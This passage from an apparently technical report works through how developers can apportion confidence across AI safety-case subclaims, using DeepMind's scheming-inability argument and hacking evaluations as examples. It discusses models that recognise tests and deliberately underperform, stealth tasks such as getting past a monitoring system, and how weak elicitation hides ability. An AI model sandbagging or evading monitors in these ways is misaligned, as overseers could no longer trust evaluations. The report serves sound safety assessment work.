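A simpler rule works for defeaters that would each sink the argument if confirmed. If the developer refutes them all, the total effort is the same in any order, so the order matters only when one of them is confirmed and the work can stop. With probabilities p₁ and p₂ and efforts e₁ and e₂, starting with defeater 1 takes an expected effort of e₁ + (1 − p₁)e₂, and starting with defeater 2 takes e₂ + (1 − p₂)e₁. Starting with defeater 1 is better if

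p₁/e₁ > p₂/e₂.

The developer should therefore investigate defeaters in order of probability divided by effort. For the two in the example, the ratios are 1.25 and 0.81. Starting with undetected attacks takes an expected effort of 0.80, compared with 1.01 for the opposite order. The additive score gives nearly the same numbers because the impact term is so small. It therefore works well for defeaters of this kind, but badly for those that would only shift confidence a little. For the latter, the developer should estimate how likely each investigation is to change the release decision, and divide the value of that change by the effort.

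Probability estimates may not separate the defeaters much. Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of a small OpenAI model act as an expert panel and estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters to the original cyber template. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. When estimates are that close, the order within that group depends mostly on effort, which the developer can usually judge better than the chance that a defeater is correct.

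## A target apportioned across a dangerous-capability argument

Suppose a developer wants to release a mid-sized model on the grounds that it can't break into a well-secured company network without human help. (This would be hard to argue for the strongest models of late 2026, which have broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.) The developer estimates that if the claim is false, the chance of a serious break-in over the first six months is 10%, and it will tolerate a chance of 0.5%. The permitted doubt is therefore 0.5% / 10% = 5%, and the confidence target is 95%.

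The main evidence is a low score on a set of hacking tasks. That score supports the claim only if all five subclaims in the table are true. The confidences are invented for illustration.

| Subclaim | Confidence | Doubt | Equal share of 5% | Share in proportion to present doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coverage: the test tasks cover what the harm requires | 93% | 7% | 1% | 1.15% |
| B. Elicitation: the testers brought out nearly all the model's ability | 90% | 10% | 1% | 1.64% |
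| C. Effort: the model did not deliberately underperform | 95% | 5% | 1% | 0.82% |
| D. Score: the measured score is reliably below the threshold | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.08% |
| E. Persistence: ability stays below the threshold during deployment, despite better tools or further training | 92% | 8% | 1% | 1.31% |
| Total | | 30.5% | 5% | 5% |

Multiplying the confidences gives

0.93 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.995 × 0.92 ≈ 0.728,

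and adding the doubts gives 1 − 0.305 = 0.695. The target requires about 99% confidence in each subclaim, and only the one about the score has it. Even if the doubts overlapped, the 90% for elicitation would cap the whole.

### Task coverage

Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit argument of this kind in 2025. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not do severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth to match the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about its own deployment, can use them and seeks out more. Lacking either ability would therefore be enough to prevent such harm. DeepMind tested the model on five stealth tasks and eleven awareness tasks, and concluded that it lacked the necessary abilities.

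Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the argument and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that nine of the eleven awareness tasks all test whether the model notices that it can't finish a job without changing a configuration file. The other two test one further ability each, so there are about three distinct tests. Most of the tasks take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many sessions. Of the five stealth tasks, only two gave the claim useful support, one on covering tracks and one on getting past a monitoring system. The others partly measure planning or persuasion.

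Tasks can also miss the harm because the developer has misjudged what the harm requires. The reviewers question whether severe harm needs so much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These cases show that a single change can do enormous damage once it gets through ordinary checks, so a model might need to hide much less than DeepMind assumed. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could manage without stealth.

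The review found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does badly on these tasks but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. It gave no probabilities because the judgements were too subjective and the evidence overlapped. A confidence of 93% in coverage would be generous for evidence like this.

Hacking tasks are closer to the harm they stand for, but the choice of tasks still matters a lot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. A developer with only the newer set might have concluded that the model had little ability. DeepMind judged that the model had reached the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level above it, and kept its safeguards in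 place.

### Elicitation

A low score may mean only that the testers stopped the model too early. Models work through a task by generating tokens (short pieces of text), and testers usually cap how many a model can generate. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the cap for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let each model submit answers repeatedly, and ran every task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without. The table shows the average gain over results at the usual cap.

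| Test | Usual cap, in tokens | Raised cap | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

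The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varies widely between models. The gains on the two programming tests are small largely because their usual caps are already high. HealthBench's cap is low, but raising it still made almost no difference. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for weak elicitation and has to measure the effect on its own tasks.

The effect is large for hacking. McFadyen and colleagues also had results for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts the scores into the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80%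 of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the trend continued, four more doublings, to 800 million tokens, would bring the model to about 52%. If a developer had set its threshold at 50%, the model would have looked comfortably safe at 2 million tokens and fairly safe at 50 million.

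If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, the developer can't say that testing brought out nearly all of the model's ability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found no plateau. Even a plateau may reflect poor tools or badly managed memory instead of the model's limit, as McFadyen and colleagues point out. Scores also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't. Attackers often get such feedback because they can see whether a break-in worked, so a test without it could understate what the model would do for them.

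A developer that tested with one set of tools at 2 million tokens would have little basis for 90% confidence in elicitation. It could reasonably claim more confidence if scores had levelled off under several different set-ups.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also score low by holding back an ability it has. To do this strategically, it would have to recognise the test and then deliberately underperform. There is now strong evidence that models can recognise tests.

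*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The score was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, so today's models can probably do better.

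These figures come from asking models directly, and a model in the middle of a task may not consider the question. Li and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every case.

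A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models that recognised a test usually behaved more safely, but sometimes worse. That study measured how models choose to behave, not how well they can perform, so it gives no rate of underperformance on ability tests.

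The doubt about effort is the chance that the model recognises the test, multiplied by the chance that it would then hold back. A cautious assessor will set the first chance close to one. The second must then be no more than about 5% for 95% confidence, and about 1% for the 99% that the target needs. None of this evidence can support a figure that precise. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

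DeepMind's argument has a particular difficulty because it tests for situational awareness, which a model would need in order to recognise a test. A model that fails these tasks may lack situational awareness, or may have enough of it to fail on purpose. The reviewers note that DeepMind listed deliberate underperformance as a limitation but took no measures against it. Low scores on these tasks are good evidence of inability only if the assessor has other reasons to think that the model was trying.

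### The measured score

The subclaim about the score is the only one of the five that a developer can support by counting. Suppose the model makes n independent attempts and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

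p ≈ 3/n.

| Attempts without a success | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 13 | 21% | 23% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 21% on challenges of that kind. Many of AISI's tests run each task five times, and five failures at a single task are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

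Higher confidence requires few extra attempts. The 3 in the formula becomes 5.3 for 99.5% confidence and 9.2 for 99.99%. If the developer's threshold is success in 10% of attempts, 51 straight failures give 99.5% confidence that the model is below it, and 88 give 99.99%. Strictly, 99.5% confidence means that a model at the threshold would fail 51 times in a row less than 0.5% of the time. But an assessor who started by treating every success rate as equally likely would also conclude that the probability of the model being below the threshold is about 99.5%.

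The attempts have to be independent and a fair sample of the tasks in question. Fifty-one attempts at one task are weak evidence about other tasks. For a model that failed all eleven of DeepMind's awareness tasks, the upper limit on its success rate would be 24% if the tasks were independent, but 63% if they amounted to only three distinct tests. Gemini 3 Pro in fact solved three of the eleven, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 56% even if all eleven were independent.

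The threshold can be uncertain too. DeepMind set its stealth threshold by comparing the model with people, but it had few human results, and they varied a lot. Running the model more times would not make the human results more reliable.

### Ability after release

Testers measure a model on one day, but the claim has to hold for six months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for AI than for traditional engineering, where a design stays fixed between certifications. Fine-tuning, new tools and new prompting methods all change what a model can do, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model is updated.

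Direct measurements of such gains for dangerous abilities are scarce. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example from ordinary office-style tool use. Its method identifies the skills an agent lacks and trains it on them. Training on two such skills, recovering from permission errors and reasoning about dates, raised the average score on 129 scenarios from 0.41 to 0.56, and the number of perfect results from 19 to 26. Better prompts without further training brought the average to 0.52. Gains in hacking could be larger or smaller, but a model that just misses a threshold at release could clearly pass it later without any breakthrough.

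Cheaper computing has a similar effect. AISI points out that as the price per token falls, more people can afford the large budgets that bring out a model's full ability. If a developer tests only up to the budget a typical attacker can afford today, its result will go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

Developers say little about how they allow for later enhancements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 25% for its account of them. The framework mentions a "safety buffer", but doesn't describe which enhancements the company considered or how it worked out that the buffer was wide enough.

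As the external review of DeepMind's case notes, situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are trying to increase an ability that the argument requires the model to lack. The review recommends that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A confidence of 92% over six months might be reasonable if only the developer can modify the model and retests it after every change, but it would be hard to defend if anyone can download the weights and train the model further.

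### The open defeaters

The study of an invented robotics company by Barrett and colleagues, from August 2026, reuses DeepMind's argument for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. It lists eleven defeaters to the inability branch, none of them resolved. They fall very unevenly across the five subclaims:

| Subclaim affected | Defeaters | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 7 | Harm may not need stealth; "basic situational awareness" has no precise definition; a model may use strategies that no human would; the tests are narrow and unrealistic |
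| Elicitation and persistence | 1 | Tools, memory and accumulated context may add stealth that the tested model lacked |
| Effort | 1 | An aware model could recognise the test and adjust its behaviour |
| Score | 1 | The human results are noisy, and the comparison is reversed on two of the five stealth tasks |
| Independence of the two branches | 1 | The stealth and awareness claims rest on the same kind of test |

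Barrett and colleagues rate three of these defeaters as high in severity: the ones about tools and memory, test recognition, and the shared method. They rate most of the coverage defeaters as moderate and think a better definition could deal with one of them. The only defeater about the score concerns the human comparison, so DeepMind could not remove any of the eleven by running the model more often on the same tasks.

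### Why more trials barely help

Suppose the developer raises its confidence in the score from 99.5% to 99.99%. By the product rule, confidence in the whole argument rises only from 72.8% to 73.1%, because there was only half a point of doubt about the score to remove. Raising confidence in elicitation from 90% to 97% would instead raise confidence in the whole argument from 72.8% to 78.4%.

A developer may still be tempted to work on the score because improving it is cheap. The 37 more runs needed would cost around $370, based on the average of about $10 a run that AISI paid with a cap of 50 million tokens. With a threshold of 10%, each further failure multiplies the remaining statistical doubt by 0.9, so the developer knows before starting that another 22 failures would cut it to a tenth.

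Doubt about validity doesn't shrink in this way. If the tasks leave out something an attacker would do, every run will leave it out, and a model that is holding back can do so on every run. Reducing these doubts takes other evidence, such as new tasks, new tools or a study of the model's internal workings, and nobody can say in advance how much doubt each will remove. Elicitation can be particularly expensive. If the success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, checking for the next few points takes twice as many tokens as checking for the previous few.

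A report that gives a narrow confidence interval for the score can therefore make an argument look much stronger than it is. In this example, the interval accounts for 0.5 of the 30.5 percentage points of doubt.

### When the budget is overspent

The developer's argument leaves about six times as much doubt as its confidence target allows. The developer can narrow the claim, require a wider margin below the threshold, add independent support, or stop relying on inability. The table shows the first three options in turn, after the extra trials, with illustrative effects on each doubt in percentage points.

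| Change | Coverage | Elicitation | Effort | Score | Persistence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 30.5 |
| 37 more runs | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0.01 | 8 | 30.0 |
| Claim covers three months, not six | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0.01 | 4 | 26.0 |
| Wider margin below the threshold | 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.01 | 2 | 17.0 |
| Second set of tasks from an outside team | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.01 | 2 | 13.0 |

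The developer can reduce doubt by narrowing the claim. A shorter period leaves less time for better tools to appear. The table assumes that doubt about persistence grows in proportion to time, so halving the period halves that doubt. The robotics company's three-month claim also requires a new check after any change to the model version, its software tools or its permissions, before the agent can merge code again. The developer could also narrow the content, for example by claiming only that the model fails these particular tasks at up to 50 million tokens. That would remove most of the doubt about coverage from the claim, but the decision-maker would still have to judge whether failing those tasks makes the model safe.

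The developer could widen the margin by requiring the model to fail at easier tasks as well, so that a moderate improvement would not carry it past the threshold. This protects against weak elicitation and later gains, which usually shift a score by a limited amount. It does much less for coverage or effort, because widening the margin on the wrong tasks doesn't help, and a model that is holding back can fail the easier tasks too. Google DeepMind says that it includes a safety margin for uncertainty in its threat models and tests, and that it applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

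**Independent support.** DeepMind's argument appears to have this built in, because lacking either stealth or awareness would be enough. Suppose each branch had the five confidences in the first table. If the branches were fully independent, confidence that at least one holds would be 92.6%. But they share a model, a test method and probably a testing team. If elicitation, effort and persistence are each true or false for both branches together, and only coverage and score are separate, the figure is

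0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92 × (1 − (1 − 0.93 × 0.995)²) ≈ 0.782.

The second branch then adds only about five points to the original 72.8%. Even this is an overestimate, because both branches also depend on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. The reviewers reject that premise and recommend that DeepMind show that the model has neither stealth nor awareness. On the same assumptions, confidence that it has neither would be about 67%. A different kind of evidence would help more, especially evidence about effort that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests.

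After all these changes, the total doubt is still 13%. Doubt about effort alone uses up the whole 5% budget. Nothing in the table reduces it, and on present evidence it is the hardest doubt to reduce.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that the robotics company drop the inability branch. Their draft criticises DeepMind's argument but still uses it for support. They also argue that the argument was never purely about inability, because it assumes human oversight, which a customer doesn't acquire along with the model. They expect inability arguments will probably not be viable for the most capable systems.

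The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model reaches this level when significant damage to human control "cannot be ruled out". The commentary criticizes this criterion as vague and says it is unclear which tests would decide it. The criterion gives no number, so a reader can't tell whether 13% doubt would count as ruling out the damage.

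Dropping the branch makes sense for an argument with eleven unresolved defeaters, since any figure for it would be a guess. The developer of the mid-sized model is in a better position if it can defend its 13%. It can't release the model on the inability claim alone, because the chance of a serious break-in would be up to 0.13 × 10%, or 1.3%, and the tolerable level is 0.5%. But it can release the model with safeguards that cut the chance of a serious break-in, given a capable model, from 10% to about 3.8%. Without evidence of inability, the safeguards would have to cut that chance to 0.5%.

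## How far confidence can be treated like reliability

The 13% doubt left in the worked example is a sum of invented figures. A real developer would have to obtain such figures, then combine them with methods that engineers designed for valves and sensors. Those methods make sense here only if subclaims behave like parts in series, someone can measure confidence in them, the list of subclaims is complete, and more work can raise confidence in each one to the required level.

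### Subclaims as parts in series

The comparison with parts in series is the strongest, because the sum-of-doubts rule applies to both subclaims and parts. Both can also fail from a shared cause. Barrett and colleagues point out that the people who detect attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline may share a budget and staff, so one shortage could defeat all three subclaims. Adding the doubts then overstates the total doubt, but the sum is still a valid upper limit.

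A doubt nevertheless differs in kind from a failure rate. If a valve fails on average once in 100 demands, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent demands is 63%. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that an inability claim is false, and 100 companies use the model. The chance that any of them has a dangerous model is still 1%, but if one does, they all do. The average number of bad cases is one in both examples. Engineers can estimate the valve's failure rate from its record, but a single claim, which is either true or false, produces no such record.

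### Telling 99% from 99.3%

The seven-day claim needs about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts to reach 95% overall. If each part is at 99%, the doubts add up to 7%, which exceeds the 5% the target allows. It is unclear whether anyone can tell 99% confidence from 99.3%.

The only direct way to check whether an assessor's confidence matches their reliability is to compare their past judgements with what turned out to be true. It would take roughly 6,000 claims with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 0.7% from one of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Even a perfect record would have to cover 427 claims to show, at the 95% level, that the error rate is below 0.7%, and nobody has a record that long for claims about frontier models.

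People can become well calibrated, meaning that they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% confident, but only with the right feedback. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews older research that found experts very well calibrated in some occupations and very poorly calibrated in others. Expert bridge players, who see the result of every hand and analyse it in detail, were well calibrated. Experience without such feedback was not enough, and experts who found themselves wrong often looked for the cause elsewhere. An assessor of AI models resembles the spreadsheet developers in that paper, who rarely test their finished work and so rarely learn about their mistakes.

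*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that the probabilities stated by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, differ from the actual frequencies by about three to five percentage points on average. That average covers all levels of probability, so the gap may be smaller near certainty. But the average gap is at least ten times the difference between 99% and 99.3%.

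If an assessor were three points too confident about each part of the seven-day claim, the true figure for each would be 96.3%. Confidence in the whole would then be 74% by the sum of doubts or 77% by the product rule, instead of 95%. Random errors in both directions would partly cancel out, but consistent overconfidence would add up.

### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues tried to get more reproducible probabilities by replacing human experts with language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Their panel had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sharing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. It ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards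 instances whose answers changed less between rounds.

The first test of the panel used 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated, although the humans had more recent information. The panel's forecasts were also wrong more often on questions where the panellists disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

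The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to the original cyber template was correct. The second column shows the average and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% ± 4 |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% ± 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% ± 5 |
| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% ± 5 |
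| Developers have incentives not to shut down | 67% ± 6 |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% ± 4 |
| Developers see too little of how others enhance the model | 62% ± 7 |
| Models scheme and get past fine-tuning | 19% ± 5 |

Taken at face value, these figures seriously undermine the argument. The chance that none of the eight defeaters is correct is at most 27%, however they overlap, and would be about one in 3,700 if they were independent. But Barrett and colleagues expected developers to deal with most of these defeaters before relying on the argument.

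The small variation between runs, which they count as a strength, shows only that the procedure repeats its answers, and those answers may be wrong. Fifty copies of one model have the same knowledge gaps, and the weighting rewards panellists for sticking to an answer whether or not it is right. A variation of four to seven points is also several times the 0.7 points of doubt allowed for each part of the seven-day claim. The panel's caution probably helped on Metaculus, but it is a handicap when judging claims that need 99.3% confidence. A hundred questions are also too few to test calibration at that level, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get fewer than one wrong on average.

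Later forecasting systems are better designed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) recommends searching for evidence, combining independent runs, having a supervising model reconcile disagreements, and correcting the results statistically. The Delphi panel did not search for evidence, and its members saw one another's answers after the first round.

The models of 2025 were also least reliable at the high confidence levels that safety arguments depend on. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70%, after which its accuracy dropped sharply. Another model gave probabilities close to 100% for events that happened half the time. Changing the prompt to a narrative made two Claude models err in the opposite direction, giving 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), frontier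 models were consistently overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions, and most did worse than someone who quoted the base rate. Today's models may be much better, but showing that they are reliable at 99.3% would still take hundreds or thousands of resolved claims.

### Subclaims nobody listed

An engineer can take a pump apart and count its pieces, but an argument has only the parts its writers thought of. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026), a critique of frontier AI safety cases, gives an example from the cyber template, where the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no stated argument in between. Any assumptions the missing argument would make therefore get no share of the permitted doubt.

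Checklists help to some extent. Barrett and colleagues offer one for cyber inability arguments that covers undisclosed tools, interactions with other systems, and conflicts between safety cases. It also covers whether the developer has acknowledged "unknown unknowns", which no checklist can list. Monitoring after release can catch some of them, but a developer can't be sure of detecting a kind of harm that nobody has imagined.

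A developer can reserve part of the doubt budget for missing subclaims. The table shows the effect on a seven-part argument with a 95% confidence target.

| Reserve for unlisted subclaims | Confidence needed in each of the seven parts |
|---|---|
| None | 99.29% |
| 1 percentage point | 99.43% |
| 2.5 points | 99.64% |
| 4 points | 99.86% |
| 5 points | 100% |

The reserve should equal the assessor's probability that the argument depends on an unlisted subclaim that is false. A developer therefore can't shrink it just to allow more doubt about the listed subclaims. If the assessor puts that probability at 6%, the argument can't be shown to meet a 95% target, however good the evidence for the listed subclaims is.

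Having two teams search for gaps separately can help inform the estimate. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists, the standard formula gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one is missing. If only four were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, of which the teams would have found 18. Teams with the same training tend to find and miss the same gaps, which makes the estimate too low. The formula also doesn't measure how likely each gap is to defeat the argument, so the size of the reserve remains a judgement.

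### What effort can change

A team can't promise to reach 99.3% confidence in a claim of inability in the way it might promise a pump of a given reliability. Fitting a better valve makes the pump less likely to fail, but running more tests on a model doesn't change what the model can do. An honestly run study leaves confidence unchanged on average, and if the model has the dangerous ability, good evidence should move the developer's confidence further from the required figure.

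Some subclaims are about the developer's own conduct, and the developer can make these more likely to be true, much as engineers can make a component more reliable. For example, an automatic shutdown makes it more likely that a model will be offline within a day.

The developer can also change the model. Feakins and colleagues criticize frontier safety cases for concentrating on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of careful decisions throughout development, of which testing is only one step. For AI, one such decision is to alter training so that the model learns less about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although they think the volume of training data makes complete removal impossible. Where this works, it makes the inability claim more likely to be true. It also provides evidence that doesn't depend on how hard the model tried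 in tests, which was the hardest doubt to reduce in the worked example.

### The NASA critique

Even accurate confidences are of little use if the method for combining them is unsound. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian belief networks, one used weighted averages, and six used theories that separate disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence about it. Most proponents supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer.

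Graydon and Holloway managed to reproduce the proponents' examples for ten of the twelve methods. They then altered the examples and checked whether the results still made sense. Starting from the proponents' own examples made it harder to object that they had misapplied the methods. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve.

Besides the case in which many strong subclaims hide one weak one, Graydon and Holloway found a method in which confidence in completeness barely affected the result. In the method's example, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the completeness of the list from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

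They argue that one good example can't show that a method is trustworthy, while one bad result shows that it sometimes isn't. They want better validation, for example from controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone uses such a method to decide whether a critical system may enter service. They worry that the appearance of rigour will lead decision-makers to trust what an earlier critic called "superficially plausible nonsense".

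Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the bad results come from applying calculations to arguments that are already unsound. Under their own method, a hazard list with 0.01% confidence in its completeness would fail the logical check before any calculation. Their formulas also treat completeness more sensibly, multiplying confidence in the hazard claims together by confidence in the list. If the first is 90%, then 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5%, and 0.01% gives 0.009%.

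This answers the examples but not the call for validation. Bloomfield and Rushby support their formulas with probability theory and invented illustrations, and they don't compare the results with real outcomes. AI developers could run such a comparison by having assessors apply the method to inability claims about older models, using only the evidence available at the time. By now, better prompting and tools will have shown some of those claims to be false.

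Bloomfield and Rushby also use confidence numbers for more modest purposes than most of the methods in the NASA study do. Once an argument is logically sound, they use the numbers to compare it with alternatives, see how effort is spread across it, and decide where less assurance is enough for a lower-risk system. Barrett and colleagues reach a similar position from experience. They found the numbers hard to justify but thought that producing them improved the safety case.

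Comparing two arguments is easier than certifying one, because an assessor's bias affects both. But the bias cancels out only if the arguments have about the same number of parts. Suppose an assessor always understates the doubt in each part by one percentage point. An argument with seven parts at 1% each appears to have 7% doubt, and one with three parts at 3% each appears to have 9%. The true totals are 14% and 12%, so the assessor would choose the argument with more doubt.

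### Recording uncertainty separately

A single probability doesn't show whether a subclaim is in doubt because of bad results or because nobody has tested it much. Subjective logic keeps the two apart. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply it to a whole safety argument. Each claim gets three numbers that add up to one: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas are

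b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

A base rate, usually one half, determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the claim, so the overall probability is b + u/2. Two very different records can both give 95%:

| Observations for and against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 95% |
| 1,899 and 99 | 0.9495 | 0.0495 | 0.001 | 95% |

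Twenty more observations could change the first figure considerably but would barely affect the second. This difference matters for apportionment because dividing the budget in proportion to present doubt treats both cases alike. Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about a probability is informative when recorded separately. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a small model converted other models' forecasts into distributions over the possible probabilities. The uncertainty in those distributions strongly predicted forecasting errors, and did so better than the confidence that the models stated in words.

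An assessor still has to supply the numbers for this method. In the worked example from Herd and colleagues, three pieces of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the top-level claim has a belief of 0.74, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21. Even perfect evidence would give a belief of only 0.86, because each step of reasoning adds its own uncertainty. The assessor has to estimate that uncertainty for every step, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge gets harder as arguments grow. They also acknowledge that the independence their formulas assume often fails, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. When independent subclaims must all be true, their overall probabilities multiply as they do under the product rule, so the method doesn't change the confidence each subclaim needs.

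Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update the three numbers while a system is in use. Their example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. They convert these counts into a belief of about 0.956 in a claim about the detector's performance, then add some uncertainty to account for the quality of the data.

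That conversion confuses a success rate with confidence in a claim. The tests make it almost certain that the detector finds at least 90% of cones, and almost certain that it doesn't find 99%. Someone making an inability argument would make the same mistake by concluding that a model is 95% likely to be harmless because it fails 95% of hacking tasks.

During operation, belief in the claim rises gradually while the detector stays within its limits and drops at once when it doesn't. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from the standard rules of probability to get this quick drop. The method suits an alarm, but a developer shouldn't compare the resulting figure with a confidence target derived from expected harm, because that target requires an ordinary probability.

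### When the required figure becomes the reported figure

An assessor who knows that a subclaim needs 99.3% confidence also knows which answer will allow the release. If seven assessors are each privately 97% confident but report 99.3%, the argument appears to meet its 95% target, while their real confidence supports only about 80%.

This can happen without anyone lying. Barrett and colleagues describe building a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer wants to show that the system is safe. A team might, for example, choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the dangerous ability. Barrett and colleagues recommend having other people look for flaws, first inside the company and then outside it, and compare this to a trial with a defence lawyer and a prosecutor. As evidence that this can work, they cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile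 defence system. But opposing biases only balance if both sides have similar time and access, and outside reviewers of AI models often have much less of both.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method is open to pressure in another way, because it lets an assessor adjust a calculated confidence by a factor chosen case by case. There can be good reasons to do this, such as giving credit for a thorough argument with many small steps. But when the assessor has a required figure to reach, an adjustment is also the easiest way to make up a small shortfall.

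Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A table showing that every quota was met would make such a document more convincing. Numbers can also draw attention away from objections that nobody has quantified. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers were seriously worried about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the danger.

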